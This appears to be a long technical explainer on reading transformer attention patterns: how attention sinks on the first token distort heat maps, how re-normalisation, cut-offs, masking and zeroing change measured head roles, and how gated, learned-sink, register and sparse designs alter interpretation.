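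1 − a_i0 = σ(ln(exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii)) − s_i0)

where σ is the sigmoid function. For "back", the logarithm of 11.1 is 2.41. Subtracting 4 gives −1.59, and the sigmoid of that is 0.17.

The weight left for the other tokens increases with their scores, but also with their number. If the first token scores 4 and all others score 0, the remaining weight is 0.15 with ten other tokens and 0.65 with a hundred. Remaining weights are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length.

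It is less clear that the first term can be ignored. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that setting v_0 to zero barely reduces performance. But in the Llama model examined in *Contribution Weights*, perplexity rose steadily as the researchers shrank v_0. In one head, the output vector was shortest when the first token's weight was well below 1, because v_0 partly cancelled the other tokens' vectors. The remaining weight therefore gives the strength of the mixture but not exactly the size of the head's output, which can only be measured using the value vectors.

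### Two heads with the same re-normalised weight

Suppose two heads might be previous-token heads, and each has these weights in a typical row:

| Head | First token | Previous token | All others | Remaining weight | Re-normalised weight on previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

After re-normalisation, head A's previous-token weight is 0.80, meaning that four fifths of the attention that doesn't go to the first token goes to the previous one. Its uncorrected score is only 0.32, which a head that spreads its attention over many tokens could also have. The same calculation would show whether L4H7 in GPT-2 small has a middling identity score because its role is vague or because it attends heavily to the first token.

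The correction is misleading for head B. The two heads look identical on a re-normalised heat map, but their original weights on the tokens after the first differ by a factor of 20. If the previous token's value vector has length 5 in both heads, it contributes a vector of length 1.6 to head A's sum and one of length 0.08 to head B's.

The 0.80 in head B may also be an accident. A small change in a score affects the model's loss in proportion to the corresponding attention weight, so training has little influence on scores whose weights are tiny. Any preference they show may have another source, such as a chance similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors.

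If the 0.80 recurs on many different texts, the preference is a real property of head B's QK circuit, although the head hardly uses it on those texts. Some heads are idle on one kind of text and active on another, so head B may still use the preference elsewhere. If it does, its remaining weight should be higher on that other kind of text, and a researcher should measure the head's role there.

### A cut-off for rows with little left

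Vig and Belinkov had to deal with heads like B in 2019. In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57% of attention on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They considered this null attention uninformative and left it out of their statistics. (Their sentences began with an ordinary word and not a BOS token, so they also discarded any attention that a head paid to that word for its own sake.)

Entropy measures how spread out a head's attention is. Before it was computed, each row of attention weights was re-normalised without the first token. Query positions that gave more than 90% of their attention to the first token were dropped, because the small amount of attention left at those positions would have had a disproportionate influence on the average.

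With this cut-off, re-normalising can never multiply a weight by more than 10. The cut-off would keep head A's row and drop head B's. But the threshold is arbitrary, since a row with a first-token weight of 0.89 counts in full while one with 0.91 is dropped.

A cut-off also changes which rows the average covers. L5H1, GPT-2 small's top induction head, had one of the lowest entropies in the model, at 0.41. Induction heads are mostly inactive in a sentence without repetition, so this average may cover only the minority of rows where the head was active. Measuring those rows is sensible, but readers need to know what share of all rows was kept.

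### Averaging over rows

For their other measures, Vig and Belinkov summed the weights over all rows and then divided, as in the formulas given earlier, instead of re-normalising each row. This can give a very different answer from averaging re-normalised rows.

If the target has a weight of 0.4 in one row, and the weights on all tokens except the first sum to 0.5, the target's re-normalised weight is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the target has a weight of 0 in another row, where that sum is 0.01, its re-normalised weight is 0.

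| Rule | Share of attention on the target |
|---|---|
| Re-normalise each row, then average | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.40 |
| Add up the weights, then divide | (0.4 + 0) / (0.5 + 0.01) = 0.78 |
| Drop rows with over 90% on the first token, then apply either rule | 0.80 |

Dividing the sums is the same as averaging the re-normalised rows with each row weighted by its remaining weight:

Σ_i (1 − a_i0) r_i,target / Σ_i (1 − a_i0)

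The second row hardly affects the ratio of the sums because the head was almost idle there. If instead the target had no weight in the first row and the whole 0.01 in the second, the average of the re-normalised rows would be 0.50, while the ratio of the sums would be 0.02. Dividing the sums is usually better for claims about what a head does when it is active, and it needs no cut-off, but a few rows with large remaining weights can determine the result.

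The rule can also preserve differences between heads that re-normalising each row would erase. Vig and Belinkov computed the share of a head's attention that comes from each part of speech, which depends only on how much weight each query token gives to tokens other than the first. In the earliest layers, where heads gave the first token little attention, the shares matched how common each part of speech was. Later heads were more selective, and the ten that attended most from punctuation were all in the last six layers. If each row had been re-normalised to sum to one, all heads would have had the same shares.

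Recent papers that state their re-normalisation rule use different ones. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) measures how heads attend from the end of a prompt to seven symbols of an unsolved sequence. It averages the rows of 25 trials and then divides the seven values by their sum, so trials in which a head mostly attended elsewhere count for less. Heads with almost no attention on the seven symbols get no score and are ranked last. This is a good way to handle a head like B, which would otherwise rank near the top.

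Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, use a geometric average. They average the logarithms of the weights at each position, take the exponential, and rescale the result to sum to one. Removing the first token before or after averaging gives the same re-normalised pattern, because re-normalising multiplies all the remaining weights in a row by the same number, which the final rescaling cancels.

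That is convenient, but geometric averages are very sensitive to small weights. Suppose each row in the two-row example has just one other token, and the target's re-normalised weight in the second row is 0.0001 instead of 0. The geometric average then gives the target a share of only 0.02. The method also requires the same positions in every row, so for language models Papamichalis and Ruane used only attention to the first 64 tokens of each text.

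### Which tokens to leave out

Removing position 0 is enough only if it is the only sink. Some researchers remove the first four tokens because Xiao and colleagues kept those tokens when they shortened a model's memory. Papamichalis and Ruane tested how much this choice matters by asking which of two heads has a re-normalised pattern more like a third head's. When they compared patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, removing four tokens instead of one changed between 1% and 21% of the answers, depending on the model.

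Removing more tokens also removes more real information, especially in short texts. A reasonable approach is to check which columns act as sinks for the head, and to remove the same columns for every head in a comparison.

Another option is to reduce the first tokens' weights without removing them. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention weights to decide how much each token of an answer should count when a model learns from preferred and rejected answers. It sets the weights of the first K tokens of an answer to the average weight and rescales the rest. In a 20-token answer with K = 4, the first four tokens get 0.05 each and the other 16 share 0.80. The ratios among those 16 stay the same, as in ordinary re-normalisation. This rule suits training, where the opening words should still count, but it has a drawback for studying a head's role because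 it replaces measured weights with made-up ones.

Researchers can also leave the attention weights unchanged and read only the rows for positions that matter to the task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how Gemma-2 (9B) continues "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" with 7. They used path patching to find the heads and positions that mattered, and kept the BOS token in their heat maps. At the last equals sign, one group of heads attended to the answers of the earlier sums. Many of the heads also attended to the BOS token, but mostly at positions irrelevant to the task, so the strong first column did not obscure the attention to earlier answers. In Llama-2 (7B), two heads attended heavily to another early token, which Ye and colleagues suggest may also be a no-op. Removing only the BOS column and re-normalising would have kept this second sink and increased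 its share of the attention.

### What changes in the usual measures

Re-normalisation affects entropy in a way that can be worked out exactly. The entropy of a row is −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij, which is 0 if all the weight is on one token and higher the more evenly the head spreads it. Papamichalis and Ruane split it into two parts:

entropy of the row = H_b(a_i0) + (1 − a_i0) · (entropy of the re-normalised row)

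H_b(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of the split between the first token and all the others. For "back", the two terms are 0.45 and 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.14, which add up to about 0.60. The re-normalised row has a higher entropy, 0.83, because removing the dominant token leaves a more even spread.

The correction can reverse which of two rows looks more focused. For example, one row might have weights of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and another 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005. With the first token included, their entropies are 0.23 and 0.70, so the first row looks more focused. Without it, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.008, because the first row's remaining attention is evenly divided and almost all of the second's is on one token.

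Re-normalising matters for claims that attention becomes more focused during training. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, average entropy fell by about 1.6 between the first checkpoint tested and its lowest point, but the entropy of the re-normalised rows changed by only 0.07. Nearly all of the fall came from growing attention to the first token. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the re-normalised entropy fell by about 70% as much as the full entropy, so attention to the other tokens did become considerably more focused.

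Average attention distance changes even more, because the first token is usually far away. If a head at position 100 gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to the previous one, its average distance is 60.4 tokens with the first token included and 1 without it. Including the first token would make this previous-token head look like a long-range one and make the average grow with the length of the text.

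Re-normalisation can only raise induction scores, because it divides the weights by a number below 1. L5H1 already scores 0.936 on repeated random tokens and can't exceed 1, so the correction can't change the conclusion that it attends to the induction target. L10H7's score of 0.367 could become anything from 0.367 to 1. The correction therefore mostly reorders heads with middling and low scores, including nearly idle heads like B. More heads will exceed a fixed induction score after re-normalisation, even though the model hasn't changed.

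Comparisons between heads are affected too. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three rows:

| Row | First token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Re-normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20, 0.80 |

On the full rows, p is closer to r (distance 0.08) than to q (0.26). After re-normalisation, p and q are identical, and r is 0.85 away from both. In nine language models, removing the first token changed which of two heads was more like a third in 31% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were random.

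In the same paper, Papamichalis and Ruane repeated an analysis by Clark and colleagues, who had grouped BERT's heads by the similarity of their attention patterns. The clearest group, heads that attend mostly to the separator token, largely disappeared when Papamichalis and Ruane removed the special tokens and re-normalised the remaining weights. Those heads shared a sink but divided the rest of their attention differently.

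### What to report

Which version of the pattern is more useful depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane also removed the 20% of heads whose patterns were most like another head's, on the assumption that those heads were redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when they compared full rows and to 71 when they compared re-normalised ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 20 to 33 with full rows and to 593 with re-normalised ones. Their rule for predicting which version works better in a given model fitted the nine language models they had started with. On three new models, it was right for one, wrong for another and gave no prediction for the third.

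Researchers who publish a re-normalised pattern should therefore publish the remaining weight with it. A heat map could have a narrow extra column showing 1 − a_i0 for each row, so that readers can see which rows to ignore. For a whole head, the average remaining weight is enough, which is one minus the average first-token weight that Sok and colleagues used to choose heads to prune. For entropy, Papamichalis and Ruane likewise recommend reporting the first-token weight and the re-normalised entropy as a pair.

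A report should also state the tokens removed, the averaging rule, and any cut-off and the share of rows it excluded, since each can change the result. Head A's entry would then read "0.80 on the previous token, remaining weight 0.40, no rows excluded". Head B's would read "0.80 on the previous token, remaining weight 0.02" without a cut-off, but head B would have no score with a cut-off of 90%.

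## Does a re-normalised pattern show what the head would do without the first token?

A re-normalised pattern shows the weights a head would have if it couldn't attend to the first token and its inputs stayed the same. It doesn't show how large the head's output would be or how later layers would respond. Other attention sinks can remain, and their weights look larger after the correction.

### Four ways to remove the first token

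Researchers "remove" the first token in four ways that are easy to confuse. Let m_i be the re-normalised mixture of value vectors from the previous section, so that the head's weighted sum is a_i0 v_0 + (1 − a_i0) m_i.

| Operation | Weights on the other tokens | Weighted sum | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-normalise the recorded weights | Larger on paper only | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mask the first token's score during the run | Divided by 1 − a_i0 | m_i | Receive a different input |
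| Set the first token's value vector to zero | Unchanged | (1 − a_i0) m_i | Receive a different input |
| Delete the token from the input | Computed from new scores | Different | Different throughout |

Masking the first token gives a head the re-normalised weights only if its scores for the other tokens stay the same. They do if researchers mask the first token only in that head's layer. If they mask it in every layer, only the scores in the first layer stay the same. Heads in later layers receive different vectors and compute new scores, so re-normalising their recorded patterns does not give their new weights.

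Masking the first token changes the weighted sum by a_i0 (m_i − v_0), and zeroing its value vector changes the sum by −a_i0 v_0. Suppose the first-token weight is 0.83, v_0 has length 0.5, and m_i has length 5 and is at right angles to v_0. The change then has length 0.4 with zeroing and 4.2 with masking. Masking can therefore produce a large output from a head whose output is normally small. In head B from the previous section, it would multiply the contribution of every other token by 50.

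Researchers can also mask a sink partially. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, add ln η to the sink's score, which multiplies the exponential of the score by η. With η = 0.5, a weight of 0.83 falls only to 0.71, because the softmax re-normalises the row.

Deleting the token from the input, as described earlier, tests the model on a different text, in which another token may become the sink.

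Because masking also moves weight onto other tokens, a drop in performance doesn't show that the masked tokens carried information. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) stopped text tokens from attending to any image token in the first layer of two vision-language models. The average score on four benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 65.2. They then kept the text tokens' attention to the image but moved all of it onto one randomly chosen image token. The score was not meaningfully different from the original, so the earlier drop came from moving the weight off the image tokens, not from losing the contents of particular ones.

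In the middle layers, the same comparison gave the opposite result. On one benchmark, masking lowered a model's score from 61.95 to 51.73 and moving the weight onto one token lowered it to 49.42, so the model did need information from the image in those layers.

### A robot policy in which the BOS token mattered

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* compares masking with zeroing in π0.5, a model that controls robots. The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks, such as closing a fridge. The part they studied has 18 layers, attends to a BOS token, images and an instruction, and generates 50 actions at a time.

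The BOS token looks like a typical no-op sink. In layer 1, it receives 78% of the attention, and its value vector has length 0.73, compared with a median of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for instruction tokens.

To compare the immediate effects, the researchers held the queries, keys and values fixed and calculated how much each operation would change the attention layers' output. The average change was 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing. The formulas predict this difference when v_0 is short and the mixture of other tokens is longer.

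The averages leave out every query position at which any head gave the BOS token more than 0.9999 of its attention. Re-normalising that head's remaining weights at such a position means dividing them by less than 0.0001, which magnifies any errors in them more than 10,000 times. This left 97.2% of query positions overall but only about half in layer 1, where attention to the BOS token is strongest. The averages are therefore weak evidence about that layer.

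Masking had a smaller effect than zeroing on the final actions from all 15 starting states, even though it caused the larger immediate change. The median deviation from the original actions was 0.036 for masking and 0.238 for zeroing. The paper offers no explanation beyond the possibility that the extra weight on other tokens made up for the missing BOS vector, and the larger immediate change from masking counts against that. The results do show that the size of a change in one layer can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour.

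The researchers also ran whole tasks, 250 attempts for each condition:

| Change to the BOS token | Successes, before and after | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | 107, 140 | +13.2 |
| Set it to zero, second run | 114, 129 | +6.0 |
| Halve it, second run | 114, 128 | +5.6 |
| Mask its score | 107, 116 | +3.6 |
| Use its value vector from another task | 107, 107 | 0 |

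The BOS token affected the robot's performance, since zeroing its value vector raised the success rate. The size of the gain is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 7.0 to 19.4 points in the first run and 0.2 to 11.8 in the second. The gain from masking was not statistically significant.

Using the vector from another task made no difference overall, so it acts as a constant in the model. Surprisingly, removing this constant helps, and the paper does not settle why. On attempts that succeeded both with and without the vector, the robot took 443 steps with it and 393 without it, so larger movements may be part of the reason. A re-normalised pattern could not have shown any of this, because it discards both a_i0 and v_0.

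The same study also shows why a high rank in a re-normalised pattern is weak evidence of importance. After re-normalising over the 50 action tokens alone, the researchers found that the first and last received 5.4% of the attention between them, more than the 4% expected from an even split. Replacing the directions of their value vectors lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on where the replacements came from. Doing the same to the third and fourth action tokens lowered it by 28.4 points. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again.)

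### Sinks on image tokens

In a vision-language model, some image tokens can become sinks alongside the text sink, which is usually the first token. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that answered questions about a small object in a large image. They counted an image token as a sink if it was outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven models, these sinks received more than 15% of the attention on the image.

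The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, especially in models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. While the model was running, Zhang and colleagues set the component of each sink's key in this direction to the median for image tokens. They left the queries and values unchanged.

In the four models that had strong image sinks and could attend to the whole prompt in every layer, the text sink's share of attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while the object gained no attention. The most-attended image token had never been on the object before, but now it was in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, because the image sinks no longer ranked above the object. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

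Zhang and colleagues describe the image sinks' attention as "borrowed" from the text sink. Much of this effect may come from the softmax, because freed weight is redistributed in proportion to the weights the other tokens already have. Suppose the weights in a row are 0.60 for the first token, 0.20 for an image sink, 0.02 for the object and 0.18 for everything else. Removing the image sink raises the first token's weight to 0.75 and the object's only to 0.025. If we instead remove the first token, as the usual correction does, the image sink's weight rises to 0.50 and the object's to 0.05, so the image sink would become the brightest column on the heat map.

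Re-normalising over the image tokens alone would give the object a larger share, but this would not be evidence of hidden attention to the object. Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent during a run by spreading the sinks' attention over the other image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed about the same.

They also tried setting the sinks' weights to zero in the recorded patterns. In three models, the top image token was then on the object in 17% to 20% of images, compared with 39% to 66% after the change to the keys. Weaker sinks probably explain part of the gap, because they fell below the cut-off of 100 and kept their weights. In two models without strong image sinks, most of the tokens above the cut-off were on the object itself, so setting their weights to zero made the map worse.

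Image sinks aren't always dispensable. Most layers of Gemma-4 can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink is often outside it. In those layers, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output. Removing the image sinks changed Gemma-4's predictions much more than the other four models' predictions.

### Sinks that appear in the middle layers

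Tokens other than the first can also become sinks. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found "secondary sinks", tokens that behave normally in early layers and become sinks in later layers. Most are line breaks, digits or punctuation marks, and they can occur anywhere in a text.

In DeepSeek-14B, for example, the tokens at positions 1120 and 2768 of one text were ordinary until the MLP in layer 22 added a long vector to each, in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's vector. The secondary sinks studied lasted for between 2 and 22 layers. The BOS token's sink was weakest in the middle layers, at about the depth where the others appeared. Removing only position 0 therefore corrects the pattern least in the middle layers, where other sinks are most likely.

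Whether this matters depends on the model. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1-8B, 87 in Qwen2.5-14B and 33,727 in Qwen3-32B on the same 30 mathematical texts. A list of sinks from one model or layer may be wrong for another. Wu and Summa found that the strongest sink in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was at position 0 less than 0.2% of the time, so deleting the first column there would accomplish almost nothing.

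Removing a sink during a run can also create a new one. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) masked the strongest sink in a vision transformer, and another token became a sink in its place. When they masked that token too, a third became a sink.

### Checking for remaining sinks

Before interpreting a re-normalised pattern, researchers can compute a score for each remaining column k:

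sink score of k = mean of r_ik over all rows i from k on

Wong and colleagues apply the same average to the original weights. This average includes only rows that can attend to k, so early tokens don't score higher just because their columns are longer. Scores for the last few columns are unreliable because they average over very few rows. Researchers should compute the scores separately for each head and layer, and compare them with the scores that evenly spread attention would give.

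A high score can also mean that the head attends to a token for its content. One way to test for this is to change what the head should respond to. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question about an image with a generic prompt, the set of image sinks stayed almost the same.

Other tests compare a token's internal vectors with those of a known sink. Wong and colleagues flag a token if its residual stream vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's vector in the same layer. Zhang and colleagues instead compare keys, after subtracting the average image key. Their method separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models with strong image sinks, whereas the length of the residual stream vector failed to separate them in some. Both tests rely on resemblance to a known sink, so they could miss a sink that works differently.

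If another column is a sink, researchers can remove it, re-normalise and recompute the scores, and repeat this until no sinks remain. Removing columns from recorded weights can't create new sinks. If researchers use masking instead, they have to run the model again after each removal, as Lu and colleagues did.

Suppose a head typically gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, 0.20 to a comma, 0.06 to the previous token and 0.04 to the rest. Removing only the first token and re-normalising gives the comma 0.67 and the previous token 0.20, so the head appears to attend to punctuation. If the tests show that the comma is also a sink, removing both gives the previous token 0.60, but only 0.10 of the original attention remains. The head may then be a previous-token head that moves little information on these texts.

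## How should patterns be read in models built to avoid attention sinks?

In some recent models, a head doesn't have to put its attention on the first token to write almost nothing. Heat maps of these models look cleaner, but an attention weight doesn't always mean what it means in an ordinary model. To interpret it, researchers need to know which design the model uses and which number determines how strongly each head writes.

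In an ordinary model, that number is the remaining weight, 1 − a_i0. The table shows what replaces it in three other designs.

| Design | Examples | What replaces the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 | Nothing |
| Learned sink score | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 | One minus the weight on the learned sink |
| Output gate | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Kimi K3 | The gate's value |
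| Register tokens | Some DINOv2 vision models | One minus the total weight on the registers |

All the language models in the table except Kimi K3 come from a comparison in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

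### A learned sink score

The gpt-oss models are two language models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Each of their heads has one extra learned number, b, which enters the denominator of the softmax:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + exp(s_i0) + … + exp(s_ii))

The sink's own weight, a_i,sink, is exp(b) divided by the same denominator. The weights on real tokens therefore sum to 1 − a_i,sink, which is always less than one. The sink has no value vector, so its weight adds nothing to the head's output. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this allows a head to attend to no token.

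Suppose "Mary", "waved" and "back" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, but the text has no BOS token and the head has a sink score of 4. The three words again get weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the sink gets the other 0.83. If the three words' scores all fall by 10, their weights fall almost to zero, whereas an ordinary softmax would leave them unchanged. Because the sink score b is the same at every position and in every text, a weight in gpt-oss also reflects how well a token matches the query in absolute terms.

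Researchers re-normalise such a pattern by dividing each row by 1 − a_i,sink. The split into mixture and strength is then exact, because the sink contributes no vector. If every row of a gpt-oss pattern already sums to one, the table either includes a column for the sink or has been re-normalised.

The first token can still be a sink in these models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that in DeepSeek-V4, the first token can receive substantial attention alongside the learned sink. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to the learned sink, 0.3 to the first token and 0.16 to the previous token. Correcting for the learned sink alone raises the previous token's share to 0.32, and correcting for both raises it to 0.80.

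In gpt-oss, the first column can also be empty simply because alternate layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In those layers, most positions in a long text can't attend to the first token.

### A gate on the output

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and scales the head's weighted sum of value vectors, r_i, before the multiplication by W_O:

output at position i = W_O (g_i ⊙ r_i), with g_i = σ(W_g x_i)

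W_g is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each gate value is between 0 and 1. Some versions have one value per head, and others have a separate value for each entry of r_i. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gate controls only how strongly each head contributes. Each row of the pattern still sums to one, even when the gate has reduced the head's contribution to almost nothing.

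*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested many kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in layer 21. With a separate gate value for each entry, those figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76, so developers have a reason to use gates even if they don't care about interpretation.

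| Gate | Average gate value | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One value per entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Learned constants that ignore the input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| One value per entry, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

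The gate in the last row can reduce a head's output by at most half, and the sink remained almost intact with it. This is good evidence that heads attend to the first token because they need a way to write very little. The other weak gates have related limits. A gate whose values are shared across heads can't turn off one head and leave the rest on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it can't turn a head off just for the token that is attending.

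*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) got similar results. Gates that depended on the current input removed the sinks if each head had its own gate, while gates that were independent of it did not. But Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in models with about one million parameters, so it may depend on scale.

A gated head's attention pattern is easy to misread because it doesn't include the gate value. Suppose a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.80 and its gate value is 0.02. The previous token's value vector enters the output with a coefficient of 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, the same as in head B from the section on re-normalisation, which gave 98% of its attention to the first token. The gated head looks like a strong previous-token head on a heat map, whereas head B's heat map, from an ordinary model, shows that it is nearly idle.

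A gated pattern resembles a re-normalised one, since it shows the mixture of tokens but not how strong the head's output is. It also has the same weakness, because the pattern may be accidental where the gate is nearly closed. This could affect many rows, since the average gate value was only 0.172 when each head had one gate value.

If a head has one gate value per row, researchers can multiply each row of its attention pattern by that value. Idle rows then look dark, as they do in gpt-oss. If the first token is still a sink, the mixture over the other tokens has strength g_i (1 − a_i0), where g_i is the gate value for row i and a_i0 is that row's attention to the first token.

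When the gate has a separate value for each entry, a single number cannot summarise its effect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examined a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters and split the variation in its attention output into components. After standardisation, the gate preserved 74% of the variation in components that closely followed the sinks' columns, compared with 94.5% in components that did not. Averaging the gate over entries gave 95.7% and 99%, which hid most of the difference. A better measure is the length of W_O (g_i ⊙ a_ij v_j), a gated version of the value-weighted pattern.

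### Register tokens

Registers are extra learned tokens that don't represent any word or part of an image. They give the sink its own position, which is most useful when the sink would otherwise fall on a token with content. A BOS token already does much the same in many language models. The softmax is unchanged, so researchers can remove the registers' columns and re-normalise as usual.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, used registers in a robot controller that they based on π0.5 and built for a competition in simulated housework. Their heat maps of attention from the robot's planned actions to its three cameras had shown the same few image cells lighting up in every frame, whatever the robot was doing. Twelve cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The researchers traced this to the image encoder's position encodings, a few of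 which were much longer than the rest. One had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22.

The researchers added eight registers per camera, some similar tokens elsewhere in the model, and a learned sink in every attention layer. Early in the main training run, the registers had barely changed and the image sinks were still in place. The researchers then edited the model by hand, copying the position encodings of the brightest cells into the registers and giving each of those cells the average encoding of its neighbours. After this, the attention maps followed objects and the robot's grippers. One map highlighted a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

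The clearer maps made debugging easier, but Larchenko and colleagues have no evidence that the changes made the robot more successful. They also didn't test the changes separately, but the timing suggests that the manual edit mattered most, so adding registers to a trained model may not be enough. Their published before-and-after maps show different tasks on different colour scales, so they allow only a rough comparison.

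Their learned sinks also differ from those in gpt-oss in having value vectors. Attention to such a sink adds a learned vector to the head's output, so a head that puts most of its weight there may still contribute to the residual stream.

### Sparse post-training in GPT-2

Another way to let heads attend to nothing is to train an existing model further so that it uses as few connections between tokens as possible. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, multiplied each attention weight by a switch, m_ij, which is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise. They did not rescale the rows afterwards, so every weight in a row can be zero. Training reduced the expected number of switches equal to 1 while keeping the model's loss close to its original value.

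Making the smallest GPT-2 model sparse raised its loss only from 3.48 to about 3.50 and left 0.22% of the connections active, which is fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text. In the original model, attention to the BOS token rose after the early layers and stayed high, while in the sparse model it fell sharply after layer 2 and was about zero from layer 5 on.

The remaining patterns were much easier to study. The researchers gave both models a sequence of letters that began to repeat and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of each model's preference for the correct next letter, which was 9 in the sparse model and 61 in the original. The 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns.

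However, a role found in the sparse model may not exist in the original. On two other tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. When Draye and colleagues compared single connections within the same head, the overlap was 5% to 10%, against 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The extra training evidently reorganised how GPT-2 does these tasks. Sparse post-training is therefore more useful for building a model that is easy to interpret than for interpreting an existing one.

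### Sinks that change their function

In vision transformers, removing one kind of sink can encourage another. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without an output gate and counted two kinds of sink. No-op sinks let a head write almost nothing, while broadcast sinks have vectors that a head adds at many positions. With the gate, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80, so the total was about 11 times as high.

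Adding a separate pathway for sharing information across the whole image, along with a training penalty on sharing it through attention, reduced broadcast sinks in the gated model to 0.53 per image. Image classification accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.6% compared with 61.0% for the gate alone. The gated model had apparently been using the extra sinks to share information.

Sinks also persisted in a version of DINOv2 with registers, where the registers absorbed most of the sink attention that would otherwise have gone to image patches and the classification token. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors and acted as no-ops, but a smaller group looked like broadcast sinks. Deleting every register column from a heat map could therefore hide attention that the heads were using.

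Gated language models may put much less attention on the first token, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. A bright column in a gated model's attention map shouldn't be dismissed as a no-op, because the model's heads can already use the gate to write nothing. Researchers should measure the value vector before removing that column.

### How much easier roles are to read

Idle heads are still common in the new designs. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* estimated how active each head was by averaging the attention weight not on the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, one minus the sink weight in gpt-oss-20B, and the gate value in Qwen3-Next. In all three models, some heads were consistently active while many others had very low averages. In gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, however, a bright first column in the attention map no longer identifies the idle heads.

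A learned sink score makes a head's role somewhat easier to read, because a faint row still indicates that the head is taking little from the text. An output gate makes a heat map look clearer, but the map is easier to misinterpret unless the gate values are shown with it. Registers help most when sinks would otherwise fall on tokens with content.

The new designs may also make the QK circuit easier to study. In ordinary models, queries cluster around the first token's key, and the keys of other tokens point away from it. The same paper found that queries and keys were more varied in models with learned sinks or gates, though this evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional projections. In all of these designs, a head's attention pattern still doesn't show what the head writes.

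Some new models also have fewer patterns to read. The other 69 layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, which stores a summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and has no softmax pattern. Qwen3-Next combines linear layers with ordinary ones too. In these models, attention patterns cover only some of the layers that move information between tokens.
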